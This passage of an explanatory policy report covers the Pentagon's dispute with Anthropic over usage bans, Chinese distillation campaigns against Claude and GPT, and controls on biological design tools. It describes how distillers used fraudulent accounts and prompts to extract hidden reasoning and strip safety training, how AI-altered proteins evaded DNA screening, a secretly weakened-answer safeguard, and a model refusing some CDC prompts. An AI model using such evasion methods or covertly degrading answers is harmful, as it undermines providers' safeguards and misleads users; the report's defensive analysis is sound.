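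On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3.

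The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California case concerned a law that defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the law was aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that Michael wrote to Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

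The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic lost two to one on September 25. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the department considered authorized.

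Concern about refusals had some basis, since in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the two disputed bans existed only in the contract. The majority in effect treated Anthropic's insistence on them as evidence of what it might later build into the model. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

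The September ruling allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in defense work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive.

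### What a ban is worth against a powerful customer

Anthropic would probably not have known if the department had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance. But the department spent months trying to remove the two bans, which suggests that it expected its own lawyers, staff and contractors to follow them. A ban that the provider can't monitor may still restrain a large organization that takes its contracts seriously.

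By November the department had largely stopped negotiating over Claude and was treating it as unusable for military work. Michael told CNBC that the department wasn't using it for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained of bans on battlefield management and weapons development, which go well beyond the two uses the California court described. CNBC had reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. That wouldn't necessarily have broken the terms, since the bans still allowed much military work.

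Unless other capable suppliers impose the same limits, a ban such as the one on using Claude in autonomous weapons mainly determines whose model the customer uses. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic was cut off.

Insisting on a ban can cost a developer a lot of revenue. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic could survive that, but a smaller company might give in at the first threat. In a brief supporting a rehearing, 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all,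 according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Anthropic's best protection was that parts of the government still wanted its models. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in the spring. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May that the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation. This kind of protection lasts only while competitors lack an equally good model, and Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos.

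A statute would be more durable than either the contract or this bargaining power. If Congress prohibited using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a contract permitting "all lawful uses" would exclude it, whichever company supplied the model. The department could then insist on that wording without gaining permission for the use Anthropic had refused.

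## Stopping users from copying a model through its outputs

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. A customer who breaks this rule may produce a model with some of the original's abilities but without its provider's controls.

Distillation is a way to copy a model through its outputs. A strong model, the teacher, answers a large set of questions, and a developer trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls both this practice and training on openly licensed models authorized distillation. It calls distillation adversarial when someone copies a model through covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms.

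The student doesn't inherit all of the teacher's safeguards. Classifiers run on the provider's computers, so training on the teacher's answers doesn't copy them. The teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests carries over only if the student learns from examples of refusals, and a distiller can leave those out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student can keep strong coding abilities while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can run the model.

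Fable's cyber classifiers limit this kind of copying, because a distiller who asks for exploits gets answers from Opus instead. But Fable answers ordinary programming questions in full, and a student model that improves at programming may also improve at finding security flaws. An account with Red Team Access would be even more useful to a distiller, since it could supply the exploits directly.

Distillation itself is not illegal, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, a Reuters report from November 2026. Providers therefore rely mainly on contracts, which are hard to enforce against a foreign company that hides its identity.

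### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies were also evading its regional restrictions.

In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) named the same companies and three more. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), puts the total at billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024. The table combines Anthropic's figures with the agencies' claims about each company, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

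| Company | Anthropic's account, February 2026 | US agencies' account, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges, on reasoning and grading | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million, on agents, coding and vision | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million, on coding agents and tool use | Extraction of reasoning and training data |
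| Alibaba | Not named | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | Not named | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic connected the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's public product plans. This evidence makes the accusations credible, but outsiders can't check the records. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The agencies claim only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the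 campaigns.

Besides collecting Claude's answers, DeepSeek had it grade responses against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward a student model for better attempts. DeepSeek also asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. A student model can therefore lose its teacher's restrictions and gain different ones. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios made the related complaint that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep outputs neutral and truthful, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

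### How much distillation explains

US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. It said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Some of this copying is done openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was that the answer to one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

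The US official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Part of the dispute is about cost. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model, and the US agencies object that this leaves out the true cost of the data it got through distillation. If they are right, the figure understates the cost of building such a model, but it doesn't show how good the model would have been without that data. The legal website Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improved a model. The best test would be to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers, and only the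 companies involved have the data to do that.

Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, and argues that distillation makes China's progress look like proof that the controls have failed. Chinese developers would prefer to credit their own engineers. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. It very likely saved the Chinese companies time and money, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause of their progress.

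### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

A provider can make copying harder by giving every user less information. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. A distiller who has only the text trains the student to reduce

*−log q(x)*

where *x* is the token that the teacher wrote and *q(x)* is the probability that the student gave it. With the teacher's full probabilities, *p*, the distiller can instead reduce

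*−Σ p(v) log q(v)*

which adds up the terms for every token *v* in the vocabulary. The student then also learns which other tokens the teacher considered and how likely each was. Suppose the teacher gave the second most likely token a probability of 6%. A distiller who sees only text would have to repeat the same prompt about 560 times to estimate that number with a typical error of one percentage point.

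Withholding the probabilities also deprives honest customers of useful information. For example, a company that sorts insurance claims with a model could use low probabilities to decide which claims a person should check. Withholding them makes each example less informative for training a copy but doesn't prevent distillation. The Frontier Model Forum describes adversarial distillers as typically working from outputs alone.

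Providers also typically hide the full chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, and may show a summary instead. These steps make excellent training data because they contain the method for solving a problem as well as the solution. Without the full text, honest users find it harder to see where the model made a mistake.

Distillers have found several ways around this. They ask for step-by-step solutions to hard problems, submit draft reasoning for the model to correct, or have the model grade an answer and explain its method. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. The resulting text may differ from the steps the model originally took, but a student model can still learn from it.

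The effort that distillers put into recovering hidden reasoning suggests that hiding it hinders them, but it has not stopped them. By mid-2026 Z.AI had used outputs from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its own models' chain-of-thought reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

### Limiting volume and finding coordinated accounts

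Request limits work poorly against someone with thousands of accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, little more than two of the 300-exchange coding sessions in the earlier example. Some accounts must have sent far more, and Anthropic doesn't say how long they were active. But a lifetime limit low enough to stop the average account would also stop many working programmers. A limit would also do little against a small project such as the one in Shanghai, which used only about 5,000 answers.

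Providers therefore look for accounts that act together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any consultant might send such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, look much more like a data-collection project. Shared payment methods and synchronized timing are further clues. The US agencies also suggest looking for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use, and sudden changes in identifying data.

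Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign this way while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. By then the campaign was very large. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Banning accounts has limited effect because distillers replace them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. So far, detection has helped developers identify the companies responsible more than it has helped stop them.

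Efforts to stop copying also subject honest users to extra checks and mistaken suspicion. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because distillers most often exploited these routes. Students and new companies are among those least able to prove an established record. A business that runs automated jobs overnight may also look suspicious, because distillers' software runs at all hours too.

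Fable's fallback also covers certain distillation requests, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch. A distiller whose requests trigger the fallback can copy only the weaker model. But a teacher who wants worked solutions, or a developer who uses Fable to grade another model's answers, may send the same prompts as a distiller. Anthropic's launch report has a long section on tests of the cyber safeguards but no equivalent section for distillation.

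### Making outputs less useful for training

Another approach keeps answers correct but makes them less useful for training a student model. The agencies suggest varying responses, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching the same correct answer by different routes, and making the style inconsistent. Someone reading a single answer might not mind, but a customer whose software expects consistent answers could have trouble.

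Researchers have also proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how the system picks tokens. In simplified form, it gives each possible token a score of

*log p(v) + λd(v)*

where *d(v)* estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and *λ* controls how strongly this affects the choice. At *λ* = 0 the teacher writes normally. Higher values make the text worse for training but also push the teacher away from the tokens it would normally choose, so its own answers can suffer. The provider must also estimate the harm using a stand-in, because it doesn't have the distiller's student.

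Anthropic said in February that it was still developing safeguards to make outputs less useful to distillers without making the service worse for legitimate customers, but it reported no results. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that distillers run quality checks to detect such safeguards.

According to Help Net Security, the agencies also say that providers can send accounts suspected of distillation to a less capable model and alter the responses to confirmed distillers, in both cases without telling them. The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers and has no way to know.

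### Fable's hidden safeguard

Anthropic had already tried something similar in June with its hidden safeguard against using Fable to build rival frontier models. The safeguard applied whether or not developers trained those models on Fable's outputs. Anthropic feared helping other developers more quickly build models that would pose risks like those of its own but might lack comparable safeguards. The safeguard restricted work on training software, training data and AI chip design.

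The original launch report, quoted by Willison (2026), gave examples of how Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's answers:

- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives
- steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small number of weights, often ones added for the purpose

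Fable would still respond helpfully in other ways. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Some early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures in addition to weakening answers. Anthropic treated these failures as a possible welfare problem for the model, and found no increase in signs of distress in the version it launched.

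The disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and critics found it within hours. Some objected to the secrecy, and others to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was increasing an imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behavior, Goldman reported.

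Anthropic announced on June 10, the day after launch, that it would switch to the visible fallback it used for its other safeguards. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and, on June 11, revised the launch report. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the whole category of restrictions removed.

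Anthropic defended the original design by arguing that a hidden safeguard can be narrower. If the safeguard is visible, people can reword their requests until the notice disappears, so it has to block a wider range of requests to catch them. Anthropic warned that the new version would therefore block more legitimate requests by mistake.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning but thought the hidden version was worse. Users who know that Anthropic secretly weakens some answers may suspect any odd answer. If people worried about 3% of requests while the safeguard affected 0.03%, they would distrust 100 answers for every weakened one. Mowshowitz would rather have a visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often, because the affected users would know about it and still get help from Opus 4.8.

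This argument is convincing for a safeguard triggered by the subject of a request, since many harmless researchers work on the same subjects as Anthropic's rivals. Secrecy is easier to justify when the provider has already tied an account to a large distillation campaign, because a mistake is then much less likely. Even then, secrecy may not work for long, because a distiller with thousands of accounts can send the same prompt from several of them and compare the answers. An honest customer with one account has little chance of noticing the difference.

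## Biological models, where outputs are hard to judge

The controls described so far assume that someone who sees enough of an output and its context can work out what the output would do. For example, an engineer can test exploit code by running it on a spare machine. But a biological model may return a protein or a stretch of DNA that has never existed, and even an expert with the whole design may be unable to tell whether it would do harm or work at all.

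A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. DNA, which is also written as a string of letters, contains the instructions a cell uses to make proteins. Software can predict many shapes from the letters, but a protein's effect also depends on the cell and the body around it.

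Screeners therefore judge a sequence by its resemblance to known ones. A homology search compares a new sequence with databases of known hazards and flags close matches. Functional annotation labels parts of a sequence by what similar parts do in known organisms. Both methods work well on known hazards and their near relatives but reveal little about a protein that resembles nothing in nature.

The same uncertainty also hinders attackers. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless stand-in proteins to test how well AI tools could rewrite a protein's sequence. The tools could not yet reliably produce sequences that escaped screening software and kept the protein active. Checking the results also took a lot of time, skill and money. Design tools have improved since then, so the finding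 is less reassuring today.

### Chat models and design tools

Biological design tools learn from sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, and return designs or scores, whereas general chat models such as Claude and GPT learn from text and answer in words. People usually have to describe their task to a chat model, which gives a classifier text to analyze, but they may give a design tool only a molecular structure and a few settings.

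A few companies keep the strongest chat models on their own computers, but many biological design tools come from universities. Rosetta Commons (2025), a consortium of developers from more than 100 academic and private laboratories, lists the widely used RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN among its tools. Academics often publish such tools for anyone to download, and a provider cannot control the outputs of downloaded copies.

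The two kinds of model are starting to overlap. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes the company's work with its Mythos and Opus models. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model 24 hours to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. The cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so for this task, sending a request to the weaker model adds little safety unless that model has safeguards too. Chat models can also operate specialized software. OpenAI offers a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 biology databases and tools.

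### Screening DNA orders

A design can't infect or poison anyone until somebody makes it. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which screen the orders for hazardous sequences. This screening is the last check before a design is made, and the AI provider has no part in it.

The companies also check their customers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, the company often asks for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for a biosafety officer's signature.

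Wittmann and colleagues tested the sequence checks with altered versions of proteins of concern, which they produced using openly available design software. Eric Horvitz, who worked on the study, said the altered proteins "essentially flew through" the screening, according to *Biothreat hunters catch dangerous DNA before it gets made*. The researchers disclosed the weakness to the developers of the screening software, who patched it. In a larger second test, the patched tools flagged all but about 3% of the sequences.

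This large improvement shows that screeners can adapt to AI-designed variants of known hazards. The 3% figure counts sequences on a computer, so it doesn't measure how many of the missed designs would have worked. It also doesn't apply to hazards that aren't variants of anything in the databases. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that advances in design will soon require stronger tools, and recommends that screeners look for hazardous function as well as similar sequences. Screeners can do this only as well as they can predict function, so the original problem remains.

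Some buyers may not order DNA from a company at all. A benchtop synthesizer makes it in the buyer's own laboratory, where no outside company checks the customer or compares one order with the next.

The study also produced data that needed protection, because a record of which designs escaped screening would help someone evade it. Carter and Butchello describe how Microsoft and the biosecurity organization IBBIS set up tiered access to the study's data and tools instead of publishing everything.

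### Checking requests for designs

A tool's host can run its own checks before a design reaches a DNA company. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed screening both what users enter and what the tool returns. It also proposed attaching a cryptographically signed record of the design process to each design, so that a DNA company could use the record to judge what the customer was trying to do.

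*BioFirewall* (2026) argues that early checks are becoming more important because design platforms are beginning to connect directly to automated laboratories, though most of these connections only simulate experiments for now. Early checks can also be based on the purpose of a design, while a DNA company may see only the order.

Software for such checks is at an early stage. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a screen that gave the expected verdict on all eight designs in its test set. But the screen's developers wrote the test set as a specification for the rules, so the result shows only that the rules work as intended in those eight cases. Nobody has measured the error rates on new designs. The system also has to distinguish designs it could not screen from those it screened and found harmless. Otherwise, a user could get laboratory instructions for an unchecked design.

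Input screening is meant to avoid the need to predict an output's function by checking the user's request instead. *Safety First* (August 2026) argues that screening by sequence similarity is no longer adequate for biological AI models. NTI's *Risky Business* presents an input screening method for protein design tools as the first of its kind.

The output of a design tool may resemble nothing in a database, but a user who wants a new version of a known protein generally has to give the tool some information about the original. A screen may flag that information even if it would not flag the resulting design.

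But a harmless request can contain the same information. A scientist who wants a drug that attaches to a toxin and disables it has to describe the toxin to the tool. The screen must therefore also check what the tool will do with the input, or who is asking. It misses hazards that nobody has catalogued, and a user who runs a downloaded tool can remove the screen.

### Know Your Scientist

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that hosts of biological tools focus less on content and more on users. They base this approach on anti-money-laundering rules. A bank can't tell from a transfer alone whether the money came from crime, so it verifies its customers, watches for unusual patterns and has people investigate the alerts.

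The proposal has three tiers, which all apply to the same user:

- **Institutional vouching.** A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and purpose. The host decides which institutions to trust, and demands more of them for more dangerous tools.
- **Output screening.** The host compares designs with known hazards as the tool produces them. It can freeze a flagged design until a person has reviewed it.
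- **Behavioral monitoring.** The host looks for activity over time that doesn't fit the stated research. A person must decide before anyone loses access.

Suppose a researcher who has declared a project on influenza vaccines generates sequences similar to viral proteins. The screen flags them, and a reviewer releases them because they fit the project. If a researcher who has declared a project on mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) generates the same sequences, the reviewer starts an inquiry. The reviewer needs the declared project to tell the two cases apart, because neither the sequences nor the researcher's identity would be enough.

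Feldman and colleagues call content restrictions "fundamentally ill-suited to biology". They rely heavily on an earlier paper by two of them, *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025), which found that current predictive filters could not reliably flag even known threats. This is a serious objection to filters that have to predict harm from a design. It is weaker against screens that compare designs with known hazards, because the patched DNA screening tools caught about 97% of the altered proteins. It is weaker still against classifiers for chat models, which can read the user's description of the task.

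Their own second tier is a content filter, and the example of the two researchers depends on it, because without the flag the reviewer would have no reason to look at either project. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a content filter for biology shouldn't decide on its own.

Checks on users also have gaps. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution, that an honest institution may employ a dishonest scientist, and that none of the tiers work on tools that people can download. Anthropic recently cut off researchers who it believed might have been using Claude for biological weapons work. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, reports that some requests came through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with civilian and military ties. Some of those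 users would probably have passed an affiliation check. Business Standard reports some skepticism about Anthropic's findings, so this case is only suggestive.

The penalties would be heavier than in the cybersecurity programs. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff, and hosts would share lists of banned users. Sharing the lists would stop a banned user from moving to another tool, but it would also spread one host's mistaken ban to all the others. The proposal leaves the details of appeals to each host.

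### Matching access to a tool's risk

Carter and Butchello accept that most biological tools pose little danger and should stay open. Their framework, which NTI published in January 2026, sorts tools into four risk levels. A developer starts with the harmful tasks the tool could help with, then considers whether it was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Any of these may justify a higher level.

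The framework's requirements are also less strict for people who use a tool through an API (an interface to a model on the host's computers) than for people who get the full model, because the host can still monitor API users.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
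| 2, low | General protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested against new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

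An "identifiable, legitimate" user has a verified email address or phone number and a plausible affiliation. To establish a reason for access, the host might look at government identification and the user's publications. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents and call a colleague who knows the plans. A biologist who wanted the gene-therapy tool in the table could use it online with little more than a university email address, but would have to pass the checks for a reason for access to download it.

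Developers can also release only part of a model. Reviewers can judge a new method from the code alone, but the code can't produce designs until someone uses it to train a model. If developers also release the training data, anyone with enough skill and computing power can build an equivalent model, so withholding the weights protects the model only if training is expensive.

The framework is less strict than the cybersecurity programs in one respect, since it would let some users download even a level 4 model. A license would forbid them from passing it on, but the developer would be unlikely to notice if they did. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could instead keep the weights in a protected system that prevents downloads.

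The sorting is also uncertain. A good assessment requires knowledge of weapons development and of the people who might attempt it, and most developers have neither that expertise nor the money to hire it. Carter and Butchello's interviewees mostly judged the risks of their tools case by case, with little guidance, so two careful laboratories could put similar tools at different levels.

### Restricting the training data

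Another way to reduce dangerous outputs is to keep models from learning how to produce them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for new pathogen data.

There is some evidence that leaving data out of training limits what a biological model can do. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, also did poorly on human viruses after its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. But it improved when researchers later trained it on some of the missing data. Leaving data out therefore protects a downloadable model only if other people can't easily get the data and train the model on it.

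Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data that link viruses' genes to their behavior in animals and in people. Level 4 covers variants that are more dangerous than the natural virus.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping the most hazardous data in secure research environments like those that hold medical records, where results are checked before they leave. If researchers trained a model on highly hazardous data there, they could not take its weights out.

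A checker in a medical environment can count the patients behind a figure, but a checker of a biological model's outputs might have to decide whether a newly designed sequence is dangerous. Keeping the model inside a restricted environment limits who can ask it for designs and creates a record of their requests, but doesn't make the designs easier to judge. Training a large model in such an environment might also require special computing clusters.

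The levels are based on the assumption that laboratory data on what viruses do are particularly important to models' dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences, which are mostly at Level 1, tight controls at Level 4 will achieve less. The proposal also covers only new data, so models can still learn from everything already public.

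During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen, because sharing the data quickly can save lives. They could not make it secret again.

### Fable's biology classifier

Fable's biology classifier can block whole subjects, so it doesn't have to predict what a molecule will do. Anthropic made it block almost all biology at launch because tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. The company estimated that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

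The subject of a request is a crude guide to its danger. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, so an early request for help with that work could have looked like a request about poisons. Fable's launch also annoyed people because Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery while sending biology questions to an older one. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

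For the August 7 update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked inside and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Patients can now ask Fable about symptoms and lab results, students can ask about biology, and doctors get more help with clinical work.

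The 85% figure mostly describes these users. After the update, Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company said the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research but didn't publish how often it failed to do so.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether such broad blocking is necessary. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic let third parties examine a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as autonomous behavior. But it disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, even though its own conclusion about them relied largely on subjective evidence.

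### Programs for vetted life scientists

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer scientists access to models without the public safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. In June the company had planned to switch off the biology safeguards for such users, so the program appears more cautious than the original plan. The 30-day storage rule for Mythos models also applies to this program.

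OpenAI built a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test on unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics. The model's best of ten attempts to predict what the sequences would do beat more than 95% of earlier scores from human experts. Such models may eventually help screeners, but predicting one property in a well-studied system is much easier than recognizing any possible harm.

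OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April for approved business customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna, and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. On its *Request access* form, written for the preview, OpenAI asks for research with a clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse and a named person responsible for safety. The person applying must also pass a government ID check.

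A second program loosens access to OpenAI's general models for a wider range of biological work. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, members may use this access only for the purposes in their approved application, and must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over a use that broke the terms, except for government bodies that the law bars from agreeing to this.

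These programs check an organization's management as closely as its science. That makes sense if the main fear is a stolen account or a dishonest employee. It also favors large companies, which already have compliance departments. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but OpenAI offers the less restricted service only to select institutions.

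### Costs for academics and poorer countries

A small university laboratory may have good reasons to study a local disease but no staff assigned to prevent insider threats. It may also be unable to make an open-ended promise to pay OpenAI's legal costs. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South.

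To compensate, their framework lets hosts accept a reasonable explanation from a user who lacks the usual credentials. One of the experts they interviewed wanted people, not software, to weigh such cases, and another participant wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Know Your Scientist would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher who would otherwise have no access. This favors people with contacts at a trusted institution.

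An API can also be fairer than a free download. Running a large model takes powerful computers and technical skill, so a laboratory with neither gets little from published weights. If a host supplies the computing and a simple interface, more scientists can use the tool, and the host can monitor how they use it. Carter and Butchello ask research funders to pay for this. They also warn that foreign scientists may be reluctant to use a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists fear funding cuts or intimidation if they reveal their identity and research interests.

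Cheap access doesn't remove content restrictions. On August 27, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world. Under the safeguards in force at the time, a virologist with one of these subscriptions would still have got Opus 5 instead of Fable for most professional questions.

Academics who build tools have their own reasons not to restrict access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, praises the NTI framework but argues that it overlooks these incentives. Promotion committees took years to start giving credit for open-source software, and most still wouldn't count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. A laboratory that restricts its tool must also keep a service running long after the research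 grant ends, while one that publishes the weights can leave users to run the model themselves. Funders could pay the hosting bills, as Carter and Butchello recommend, but universities and journals would also have to change what they reward.

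## Widening access in stages, and the government's part in it

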